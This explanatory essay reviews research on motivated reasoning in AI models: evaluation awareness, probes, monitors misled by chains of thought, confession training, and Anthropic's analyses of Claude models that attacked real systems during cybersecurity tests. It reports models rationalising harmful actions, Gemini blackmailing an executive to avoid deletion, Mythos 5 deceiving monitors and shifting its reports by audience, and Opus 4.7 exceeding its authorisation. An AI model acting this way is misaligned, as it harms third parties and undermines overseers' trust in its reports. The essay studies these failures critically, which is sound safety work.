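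With more training, the models followed the principles less and their reasoning twisted the principles more to fit the answer that training had rewarded. One model recommended the immediate prize partly because "I may not even need it in a year". Another argued that a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry enough to oppose racism. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a scale from 1 to 5. When one of the researchers rated 50 of the same responses, the two scores matched in 27 cases and were within a point in 46.

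This is good evidence that training on decisions can change the reasons a model gives for them. It is weaker evidence about belief, because nobody checked whether the model internally represented the principles as satisfied. The instructions for the choice questions told the model to say which answer it thought correct before it worked through the principles, which makes reasoning after the fact more likely. When Howe and Carroll dropped that step, the models complied more often, but in most settings they still complied less as training went on. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment only once, so it is hard to say how much the results would vary.

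They also tested whether the reasoning would mislead a monitor, a second model that checks the first one's work. One monitor was a copy of Llama without the extra training. In a growing number of cases, it flagged a violation when it saw only the answer but approved the same answer when it also saw the reasoning. With Gemini as the monitor, this happened in at most 2 of about 60 cases. A weak monitor can therefore do worse when it sees a model's reasoning.

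Howe and Carroll distinguish motivated reasoning from *unfaithful* reasoning, which is text that doesn't reflect the process behind the answer. A model could accurately describe a biased process, or it could write a fair-minded argument that played no part in producing its answer. Only the second is rationalisation, and their experiments don't show how common it was.

### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

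Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked inside the model for signs of this. They gave three small open models multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, science, algebra and common sense, with and without a hint. The hint was either an expert's suggestion, an earlier answer attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the question's formatting that marked one option as correct. If the hint favoured option B, they classified the responses like this:

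| Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| A | A | Resistant |
| B | B | Aligned |

The researchers kept only responses whose reasoning didn't mention the hint. A reader who sees the answer B in such a response may not be able to tell whether the hint affected the answer.

Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained probes on the model's activations just before it began to reason. Given one case in which the hint would change the answer and one in which it wouldn't, the probes ranked the two correctly between 65% and 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On the narrower task of telling motivated responses from aligned ones, these early probes did about as well as GPT-5-nano after it had read the whole response. Probes applied at the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano.

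The researchers call this motivated reasoning, but changing an answer because of a hint can be reasonable. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 in B, and an expert is six times as likely to recommend B if it is true as if it is false. The expert's recommendation raises the odds of B from 1:4 to 6:4, so the model's credence should rise to 0.6. The fault is in the model's report, which presents B as the result of an argument and leaves out the expert. This is rationalisation, and a model can do it without wanting B to be true.

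The early prediction is also less striking than it may seem, because a hint is more likely to change a model's answer when the model is unsure. Hints changed more answers about common sense than about algebra. A probe could do fairly well just by detecting uncertainty, without detecting any commitment to an answer.

They also found that, with one model and one type of question, a probe could identify the option the expert had suggested with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning. Accuracy fell almost to chance in the middle and rose to 95% near the end. The hint seems to have become active again just before the model answered, though it never appeared in the stated reasoning. However, probes could often recover the hint even when the model had resisted it, so its presence doesn't prove that it influenced the answer.

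### Cues that motivate people

If models learn motivated reasoning by imitating people, the cues that produce it in people might also produce it in models. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) reran four studies of American political opinion on ten models from five families. In one of the original studies, about a 2007 energy law, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to have to justify their opinions did not.

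The models' opinions changed differently from people's. Pate and colleagues compared how people and models ranked the conditions of each study, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The highest correlation was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy study, but the same model's correlation was −0.26 in a study about oil drilling and immigration. Many models often declined to give an opinion, and only three of the ten answered enough questions in all four studies to allow a comparison.

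These results concern reported opinions, and they count only slightly against the idea that models copy human bias. A reminder of party loyalty can motivate someone who has a party, but the models had none. Giving some of them demographic details in one of the studies did not produce the human pattern either, although Pate and colleagues cite other work in which models playing a persona did reason in motivated ways. Pate and colleagues call their own models "base" models, meaning models without a persona. All ten had finished their training, so the studies did not compare models before and after reward. Howe and Carroll came closer to that comparison. Their model's reasoning became more motivated with each round of reward, so imitation of human text can't be the whole explanation.

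### Telling tests from real use

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) is the best-known study of whether models can recognise a test. Needham and colleagues showed nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, half from tests and half from real use. Some transcripts were ordinary chats, and others were *agentic*, meaning that a model had used tools to carry out a task in several steps. They asked the models about each transcript in five ways.

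They scored the answers by how often a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* gives these results:

| Transcripts | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 0.71 to 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Agentic tasks | 0.95 | 0.996 |

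Models detected typical features of tests, such as formatting and artificial web pages, and the best ones could sometimes name the benchmark. But every model answered "test" too often, and newer models were no better in this respect.

The scores don't reflect that bias, because they depend only on how a model ranks the transcripts. A model that gave every test a probability of 0.9 and every real conversation a probability of 0.7 would score a perfect 1, even though it rated every transcript as probably a test. This matters when tests are rare. Suppose a model labels 90% of tests and 30% of real conversations as tests, a likelihood ratio of 3. In a collection with equal numbers of each, 75% of the conversations it labels as tests will be tests. In ordinary use, where perhaps one conversation in a hundred is a test, the label raises the odds only from 1:99 to 3:99, so about 97% of the model's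 reports that it is being tested will be false.

A model's tendency to say it is being tested doesn't have to come from a wish. People rarely ask a model whether it is in a test unless they are studying tests, so the question is some evidence of one. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that models explicitly told they were in real use still gave a probability of between 15% and 55% that they were in an evaluation, and it treats these figures as surprisingly high. But the models were in an experiment at the time, so their doubts were justified.

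*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the transcripts and questions were different. Li and colleagues also found that transcripts of real use written by Claude Opus 4.5 looked more real to all six models that judged them than those written by other models. Some of the models' apparent skill at recognising tests may therefore be a reaction to writing style.

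All of these studies measure what models report. Li and colleagues treat a model's answer to a direct question as an upper limit on what it would notice by itself. They point out that this assumes honest answers, an assumption that neither they nor earlier researchers had tested. A model that recognised a test but denied it would get a lower score.

### The wording of the question

An earlier project from the same research programme, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, tried 162 ways of asking this. Some questions were direct, while others asked the model to help an auditor find fake conversations, or to say whether an ethics board would think a conversation met a real human need. The answers depended a good deal on the wording, and a question that worked well for one model or set of transcripts often worked badly for another. Individual questions gave poorly calibrated probabilities,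 but the average over many questions was more reasonable.

On that average, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed fairly well with the researchers about which settings looked real, with correlations of about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agentic tasks. Multiple-choice options made a chat look like a test, and typing errors made it look real. But the standard was the researchers' own impressions, which often differed, so the correlations measure how closely the models matched human impressions of realism, not how often they were right.

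A comment on the project describes a check against real use, in which the commenter asked Claude Sonnet 4 about 100 samples of Anthropic's internal coding traffic. When asked whether each exchange served a user or was a test, the model called 94 of the samples real on all three attempts. The other six looked as though they might have been internal tests. The auditor question produced many more false alarms on the same kind of traffic, so the model's apparent accuracy depended on the wording.

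The commenter had also shown the model each exchange as a document instead of adding the question to the end of the conversation. The worry was that a model questioned just after doing something harmful might rationalise its action by calling the situation fake, even if it had believed the situation was real when it acted.

Li and colleagues found an even sharper effect of wording. They showed transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, one of them in software, to GPT-5.4. When they asked whether the motive was to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance, the model's answer was measurement at most 5% of the time. When they asked where the same transcripts came from, it classified them as tests more than 89% of the time.

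These answers can be consistent. A benchmark can contain a real software fault that somebody once needed to fix, so the task is practical even though it comes from a test. "Is this real?" combines the questions of who set the task, why they set it and whether mistakes will hurt anyone. A model can be right about one of these and wrong about another. The question about harm is usually the one that matters for safety, but most of the wordings in Li and colleagues' set are about something else.

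Models also sometimes mention tests without being asked. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this *unprompted* evaluation awareness and distinguishes it from *prompted* evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

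### What models represent and what they mention

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared unprompted remarks with activations in six open models. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation, then tested it on real chats and on questions from an honesty benchmark. In every model, the probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer, so the models represented something that distinguished the chats from the benchmark questions.

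The models seldom mentioned being in a test. The researchers collected three responses from each model to each of 1,000 questions from the honesty benchmark, and used GPT-5.4 to check them for signs that the model thought it was in a test. Depending on the model, between 93.9% and 99.8% of the responses contained none. The probe's reading for a question also barely predicted whether the model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction in the activations did about as well.

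This result is one of the few that compare something like belief with a report. It shows that a model's silence about a test is poor evidence that it failed to register the test, but not that models hide what they have registered, because nobody had asked them. All the questions in this comparison came from a test, so there was less variation that the remarks could reflect.

Heidari and colleagues found that the representation could influence what models wrote. When they pushed the activations towards the "evaluation" side, the average rating for remarks about tests rose by up to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3 in one model, and by 0.7 and 0.2 in two others. This result partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a model must use a representation before it counts as belief-like.

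They also followed two models through successive stages of training. Before any training as an assistant, about 0.5% of the smaller model's responses showed signs of evaluation awareness. This rose to 3.7% after the model learned to imitate example answers, and later stages did not raise it further. In the larger model, the share rose from 0.9% to 3.4% after the imitation stage and was 6.1% in the final version, which had further training in reasoning. Much of the increase in mentions of tests therefore happened while the models were learning from examples.

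### Whether saying "test" changes what a model does

A remark about tests can also affect the decision that follows it. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models harmful requests disguised with a well-known role-playing trick. In one experiment, they wrote the start of each model's reasoning, stating that this was an evaluation. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points. QwQ-32B's share rose from 9% to 98%, while a few other models hardly changed.

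The experiment shows that such a statement can change the model's decision, whether or not the model would have written it unaided. It doesn't show that the statement works by changing a belief, because the model may simply associate text about an evaluation with examples in which assistants refuse.

A model that thinks nothing is at stake could also become less careful. In *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, Abdelnabi and Salem altered the activations associated with test awareness in several open models. This significantly changed how safely the models behaved, and the effect differed between models.

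An interpretability team at Google DeepMind found both kinds of response in Gemini. They examined its behaviour in three settings:

- In 40 simulated workplaces, a task conflicted with an ethical rule. In one, Gemini had to make a clinic's patient records complete before an audit, but some of the data was missing.
- In a guessing game, Gemini had 15 attempts to find a number between 1 and 1,024, with feedback that was wrong 30% of the time. It could cheat by opening the file that contained the answer, although the instructions told it not to cheat.
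- In a fictional company, Gemini could prevent its own deletion only by blackmailing an executive.

Another Gemini model read the full reasoning and recorded whether Gemini had clearly recognised the setting as contrived and, if so, how it had interpreted it. When Gemini had recognised this, it behaved unethically almost as often as it did overall. But it behaved better than usual when it described the setting as a trap or a safety test, and worse than usual when it described it as a puzzle or a simulation. In the blackmail story, for example, it sometimes reasoned that blackmail was the puzzle's intended solution. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided unethical actions in all three settings.

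If Gemini believed it was playing a game, some of these actions were defensible, just as an actor may threaten another actor on stage. In that case, the fault was in its belief about what kind of exercise it was in, although it was right that the people were fictional. But the record would look the same if Gemini had first chosen the action and then found a description that excused it.

The Google DeepMind team considered this possibility and doubted it. Researchers usually judge a model in these tests by what it does, so calling the blackmail a puzzle would not have helped Gemini pass. This is a good argument against the suggestion that Gemini was trying to fool its assessors, but a weaker one against other kinds of motivated reasoning. A person who tells himself that the office won't miss a few pens isn't trying to persuade anyone else. Similarly, rewarding Gemini for finishing tasks could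 make it more likely to call a setting a puzzle, even if it isn't trying to persuade anyone.

Some of Gemini's reasoning is also hard to explain by a single mistaken belief. In one attempt, it called the task "a classic AI ethics test", then later manipulated the data and exclaimed at how clever the puzzle was. The team says it has no direct evidence that Gemini's description of a setting caused its behaviour. Researchers could get such evidence by inserting the word "puzzle" or "test" into otherwise identical reasoning, much as Fan and colleagues did.

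### What models say about their own behaviour

Models also make statements about themselves, which are easier to check in one respect, because experimenters can create the behaviour they ask about. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models such as GPT-4o on examples of a behaviour, like choosing risky options or writing insecure code, without describing the behaviour in words. They then asked the models about themselves. The models trained to take risks said they were more inclined to take risks than the models trained to be cautious did, and the models trained on insecure code reported that their code was less secure. Some models could also tell that they had a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger, though by default they could not say what the trigger was.

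These reports about decisions are accurate, but the model doesn't have to observe itself to make them. The same training that makes risky choices more likely could also make words like "bold" more likely. The listener may not mind whether the model observes itself, since the description is evidence about its decisions either way.

Howe and Carroll took their questions about gambles and delayed prizes from this study, but their models produced misleading reasons. The two results are compatible, since a model could know its general tendencies and still explain a particular choice badly. Howe and Carroll ask whether this self-knowledge extends to a model's own reasoning, in which case the model might be able to warn people when its reasoning is motivated. They did not test this, and their small Llama model may have less self-knowledge than GPT-4o.

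*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, checked models' reports about their internal states. Lindsey identified the pattern of activations that went with a concept, such as text in capital letters. He then added that pattern to the model's activations while it was doing something unrelated, and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the pattern and named the concept about 20% of the time. It very rarely claimed to notice something when he had added nothing.

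A "yes" was therefore much better evidence than a "no". If the model said yes in 20% of trials with an added concept and, say, 1% of trials without one, a yes would multiply the odds that a concept had been added by 20, while a no would multiply them by about 0.8 (80/99).

Lindsey also put an out-of-place word into one of the model's answers and asked whether the word was intentional. The model usually called it an accident. If he had added the matching concept to the model's earlier activations, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. So the model was consulting its internal state to some extent, and its report was wrong because he had tampered with that state. The invented reason is a clear case of rationalisation, because Lindsey knew where the word had come from.

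OpenAI has tried to improve models' self-reports by rewarding them separately from answers. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (December 2025), Joglekar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a *confession*, an account of whether it had complied with its instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty, and the confession did not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated on a task could therefore keep any reward it got for cheating and earn more by admitting it.

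In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure is less reassuring if the model rarely misbehaved. For example, if it broke its instructions in a fifth of the cases, it failed to confess to 22% of its violations. Joglekar and colleagues also found that the model often confessed honestly before this training, and that the training improved its honesty only modestly.

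Confession training changes what a model reports, so it can help when a model registers that it has done something wrong but leaves this out of its main answer. It can't be expected to correct a mistaken belief. If a model deletes a company's records because it believes they are a spare copy, it has nothing to admit as far as it can tell, and an honest confession would repeat the mistake.

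## Claude's stated belief that it was in a simulation

Anthropic first attributed its models' attacks on real organisations to a mistaken belief of this kind. The models were doing *capture-the-flag* exercises, tests of hacking skill in which a player breaks into a machine to find a hidden piece of text. Their instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines connected to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, Claude Opus 4.7 copied and altered a real company's user records, and an unreleased research model broke into another company's systems.

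Anthropic wrote in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that these targets were simulated. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It pointed out that such exercises often include realistic details, so realism is not clear evidence that a target is real. Press reports such as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated that Mythos 5 had believed it was in a simulation.

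Some details in the July account already fitted this explanation badly. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the worry, partly because it did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, which were genuine, and partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the setting was staged.

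Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. It now identified two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning is a form of motivated reasoning in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic did not claim the opposite of its earlier explanation, and it found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

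The researchers read the models' chains of thought and paused the recorded runs to ask the models questions. They also edited the runs and let the models continue from the edited version, a method they call *resampling*. Other language models classified most of the results, so Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single percentage.

### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 reached the real internet after about 30 actions and was committing to its plan by action 67. At action 81, it noticed a sign that the internet was real. At action 82, it wrote that publishing the package in the real registry would be wrong, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. It continued for about 1,800 more actions.

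To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise such signs, the researchers showed separate copies of it each of the computer's outputs from the run, without the preceding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. In the original chain of thought, Anthropic found that the model had clearly labelled only three outputs, or about 1%, as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real. When security companies' scanners installed the package, the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

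The researchers also paused the run at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to the plan, it acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of its answers. The share stayed near 60% until about action 170, fell to about 15% by action 250, and was close to zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400.

Summarization explains part of this decline. When a run becomes too long for a model to process, a summary replaces the earlier text, and any evidence the summary leaves out is lost. But this first happened at about action 870, when most of the decline was over. After the second summary, at about action 1,690, the share rose to about 40% and then settled near 30%.

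### Evidence that changed its words but not its actions

If Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought the targets were simulated, evidence that they were real should have made it attack less often. The researchers tested this at action 58, when the model was still exploring, and at action 67. They edited the computer's outputs to make the target look more real or more fake, for example by adding details from a security certificate, then let the model continue for five turns.

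At action 67, evidence of reality raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45%. At action 58, it acted outside the exercise in roughly 74% to 89% of runs, with no clear difference between the conditions. In one run, the model wrote that a registry looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and that it was proceeding regardless. When the researchers then asked about real-world impact, the model acknowledged some in 17% of runs with evidence of reality, 10% without edits and 3% with evidence of fakery, though the first two figures are too uncertain to tell apart.

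When the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original plan. But in 22% of those runs, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. It therefore gave some weight to whether a target was real, but only when the evidence was close to conclusive. It may have had little concern about harm, or it may have assigned a far lower probability to the target being real than the evidence supported, and its actions alone can't show which.

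The model's own recent activity also affected whether it stopped. At points near its harmful actions, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped immediately in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own activity followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. The reminder was equally clear in all three cases, so a failure to understand it can't explain the difference.

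There were also five cases in which Mythos 5 saw a sign that it was not in a simulation and wrote that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Anthropic notes that none of these steps was harmful in itself. Asking only whether something will work is sensible when choosing a tool, but it would be reckless when deciding whether to attack.

### Different answers for different readers

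How likely Mythos 5 thinks harm is should not depend on who will read its answer. But when the researchers framed their question as a private note that no operator would see, the share of answers in which it acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. This suggests that training had affected its reports as well as any beliefs it had. The effect is modest, though, and the wording may have hinted that there was something to confess. Asking privately about a harm that clearly was not happening would help test this, since a hint should increase confessions there too.

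When Mythos 5 did admit some chance of harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases it withdrew the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. At action 81, for instance, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. The researchers reminded it that it had said it would not take this step against a real target. It replied that the 5% estimate had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1% to 2% or less.

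The question gave the model no new evidence about the target. An honest reasoner could lower an estimate on reflection, but this revision also removed the conflict between what the model had said and what it was doing. Anthropic infers that at least one of the two answers in such cases can't be an honest report of the model's beliefs. A less damning possibility is that the model had no settled credence and produced a new figure for each question, in which case neither figure is much use to a listener.

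Mythos 5's chain of thought could also mislead another model. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as one of its monitors, to review runs after they had finished. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. Howe and Carroll had found something similar, but their monitor was a small model.

### Weak evidence from inside the model

The researchers also looked for signs of doubt in the activations, using a tool that measures how strongly an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. They found traces of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar text used as a control. The model had not written any such words there.

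Another tool, a *natural language autoencoder*, converts activations into a paragraph describing what they represent. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated for 234 actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description treated the environment as real. In one case, the model wrote about a simulated payment page, while the tool described a real one.

These tools can produce false statements, and Anthropic regards the results as inconclusive. The 19% would be more persuasive if the tool rarely gave such descriptions when a model was working on a target that really was simulated. In 103 of 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 denied causing harm, the tool also repeatedly described it as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". But the model was writing an argument that its targets were simulated, so the description may be an accurate summary of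 the text and doesn't show that the model knew the argument was bad.

### Could a strong prior explain it?

On a more innocent reading, Mythos 5 reasoned fairly well from a false premise. Its instructions said that it was in a simulation, and many of its training settings really were simulated. The separate copies that judged 79% of the outputs to be real had no such context.

Suppose Mythos 5 started with odds of 99 to 1 that anything it encountered was simulated, while a copy without context started with even odds. Both see an output that a real system is twice as likely to produce as a simulated one. The copy's credence that the system is real rises from 50% to 67%, so it answers "real". Mythos 5's credence rises from 1% to 2%, so it still writes "simulated". Both have followed Bayes' rule, so the gap between 79% and 1% is not enough to show bias.

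The researchers had, however, asked the copies whether each output suggested that the system was real or simulated. Someone with a strong prior can agree that an output suggests the system is real and still think it is simulated. Mythos 5 hardly ever wrote anything like that, but nobody had asked it to comment on each output during the run.

How long such a prior should last depends on how much independent evidence arrives. In the middle column below, each output is twice as likely if the system is real, and the outputs are independent of each other:

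| Realistic outputs seen | Credence that the system is real | The same, if a perfect replica is possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 14% | 8% |
| 7 | 56% | 15% |
| 10 | 91% | 16% |

After six such outputs, the odds still favor a simulation, at 99 to 64. A seventh would reverse them. If each output were ten times as likely to come from a real system, two would be enough.

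But the outputs may not be independent. A simulated internet might be faithful enough to produce exactly what the real one does. For the last column, I gave this possibility 5 of the 99 parts in favour of simulation. Realistic outputs then rule out crude simulations but can't distinguish the replica from reality, so the credence that the internet is real never rises above 1/6, or about 17%. Mythos 5's remark about "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment" fits this reasoning.

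The ceiling then depends heavily on how likely such a replica was to begin with. If its share were 0.1 parts instead of 5, the ceiling would be about 91%. The replica would have had to include working email providers, a payment company's checkout page and a security vendor's live database. It is hard to see why anyone would build all that for one exercise, although a model trained extensively in imitation websites might rate it as more plausible than a person would.

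Even a justified prior doesn't excuse the decision. Take again an agent that assigns a value of 1 to finishing its task and −100 to harming a real target. It should stop if its credence that the target is real is above 1%. At prior odds of 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, its credence is exactly 1%, so a single realistic output should make it stop. An agent that assigns only −10 to the harm should stop after the fourth such output. Mythos 5 itself estimated a 5% chance that the target was real, which is high enough that the first agent should stop.

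The prior also can't explain why admissions of possible harm declined during the run. Realistic outputs should have raised the model's credence that its setting was real or, if it suspected a perfect replica, left that credence near a ceiling. A fall from 88% to 15% would make sense if the outputs in between had strongly favoured a simulation, but the separate copies thought that most of them favoured reality. The decline may have happened because Mythos 5 treated its own earlier sentences about a simulation as further evidence for one, and so counted the same prior repeatedly. This would be bad reasoning even if it involved nothing like a wish.

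Other models responded differently to the same instructions and history. When the researchers tested models on Mythos 5's transcript up to action 67, Claude Opus 5 always declined to proceed on the next turn, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. The context did not make the attack inevitable, although the models may have different priors from training, and this test covered only one turn.

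Mythos 5's decision therefore looks distorted even if we grant it a strong prior. Its reports look distorted too, because they varied with who it thought was reading and whether someone had just challenged it. Its reading of the evidence was probably also biased, but this is harder to establish because nobody has a measure of its credence independent of its statements and actions.

### The research model, which stopped when it wrote "real"

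The research model considered more seriously whether its environment was real. Its assigned target had shut down automatically, and while searching for it the model reached the public internet. The model spent about 50,000 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) testing whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. Later it recognised the name of a real company and stopped the attack on its own. In July, Anthropic described this as the behaviour it most wanted to see.

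That behaviour was partly luck. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs when the researchers reran it from the same point. When they replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, or made other details look fake, it never did.

They then tried writing the beginning of the model's reasoning themselves, a technique known as a *prefill*. The model backed off in every run that began with a statement that the situation was real, in 14% of runs with a neutral opening, and in none that began by saying that the internet was simulated. For this model, whatever it wrote about reality largely determined what it did. (The comparison with Mythos 5 isn't exact, because the line that stopped Mythos 5 appeared in a computer's output, not in its own reasoning.)

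The problem was how the research model reached its verdict. Separate copies thought that 66% of the evidence from its testing period suggested the internet was real. In the original run, the model read only 31% of the evidence that way, 38% as signs of simulation and 24% as ambiguous. The evidence was mixed, since some replies came back implausibly fast for the real internet. But when the researchers replayed this period, the model concluded in 75% of runs that the internet was simulated.

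Its errors also favored continuing the task. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence of reality, it never attacked the real targets, but it always started looking for other targets that might be simulated. It behaved differently when the instructions let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. From the point where it found its target missing, it gave up within four turns in every run. From the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of runs. Without the option to stop, calling the internet a replica was the main way it could continue.

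When asked, the model conceded some bias in every answer. It conceded the bias fully in 60% of answers, and in 28% it went on to conclude that the environment was real. These admissions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question described the bias before asking whether it was one, and a model may agree with a criticism simply because someone has made it.

In another test, the researchers asked the model whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but in 210 of those it went on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Someone who sincerely believed the target was a replica would do the same, so this behavior isn't necessarily hypocritical. The distortion therefore seems to lie mainly in the model's belief, which its decisions then follow. This is closer to the ordinary idea of wishful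 thinking than anything in Mythos 5's run, if a trained tendency to finish tasks can take the place of a wish.

### Opus 4.7, which never doubted its permission

Opus 4.7 failed to solve its exercise, searched more widely and came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. In its chain of thought, it correctly called the website real, and when asked directly, it said in 89% of answers that the company existed. It also said in 75% of answers that it was authorised to access the system. When asked for probabilities, it gave an average of 47% that the company had an arrangement with the organisers and 25% that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

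The researchers edited the run with cues about reality and cues about permission:

| Cue added to the run | Runs in which Opus 4.7 engaged with the real system | Of these, runs that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice from the system forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the user forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

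Both columns are percentages of all runs. The registration record made no difference, as expected for a model that had already identified the company as real. Opus 4.7 seems to have been wrong about having permission because it didn't question whether it did. When the researchers replayed the important moments, it questioned who owned the system or whether it had authorisation in only 1.5% of runs. It had inferred permission from the shared name and from being able to reach the website.

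In one exchange, Claude said it was 95% likely to be authorised. The researchers asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system. Claude answered that the authorisation did not cover such a system, and listed actions it should not have taken. It conceded this point in every sample. The question was leading, but Claude also had nothing to cite in reply.

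This resembles acceptance more than considered belief. Opus 4.7 had been working on the premise that it had permission, and it dropped that premise as soon as somebody asked what it was based on. Its reports about reality were accurate, but it decided to delete and copy records without checking the premise.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused a fourth incident, which Anthropic discovered in August and has examined less closely. The model never said that its environment was simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages described the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. After accidentally breaking its own target, it had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it.

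### A second set of Mythos 5 attacks

In late July, Mythos 5 attacked real people in a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of the test's 43 runs. In the worst run, the model tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and invented people to vouch for it, but the project's maintainer refused. This time, the institute had turned on internet access deliberately.

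In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the case in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. According to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* in The Indian Express, the researchers gave the model a standard summary of its progress, then either let it continue or asked whether an attack would cause harm. The attacks did not decrease when they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

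Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that attacking would harm real people. This is stronger evidence of a distorted decision than anything in the earlier transcripts, because the model's stated view of the facts was a reason not to attack. It isn't conclusive, since asking a model about harm may make it consider something it would otherwise have overlooked.

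The errors in Claude's justifications always favoured simulation. Random errors would sometimes have favoured the opposite conclusion. A strong prior could also produce one-sided errors, but it doesn't explain an attack that the model expects to hurt somebody.

Anthropic's own replays gave a somewhat different result. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that a warning in the model's notes about harm to real people cut the share of runs in which the model started the attack from 83% to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of runs, or 5% if the researchers added evidence that the developers were real. The timing of the warning clearly mattered, and explicitly mentioning harm may also have more effect than just stating who the target is. Anthropic again blamed momentum, and thought the model treated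 its approach as already validated because of its own progress notes.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked for the source of the biased reasoning in its models' training and found no single source. Between about 2% and 4% of training episodes contained mild versions of it, such as arguing that a forbidden shortcut was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. If reward had been strengthening this habit, it should have become more common as training continued. In Mythos 5 it fell from 3.4% of episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training, and in other recent models it fell or stayed about level.

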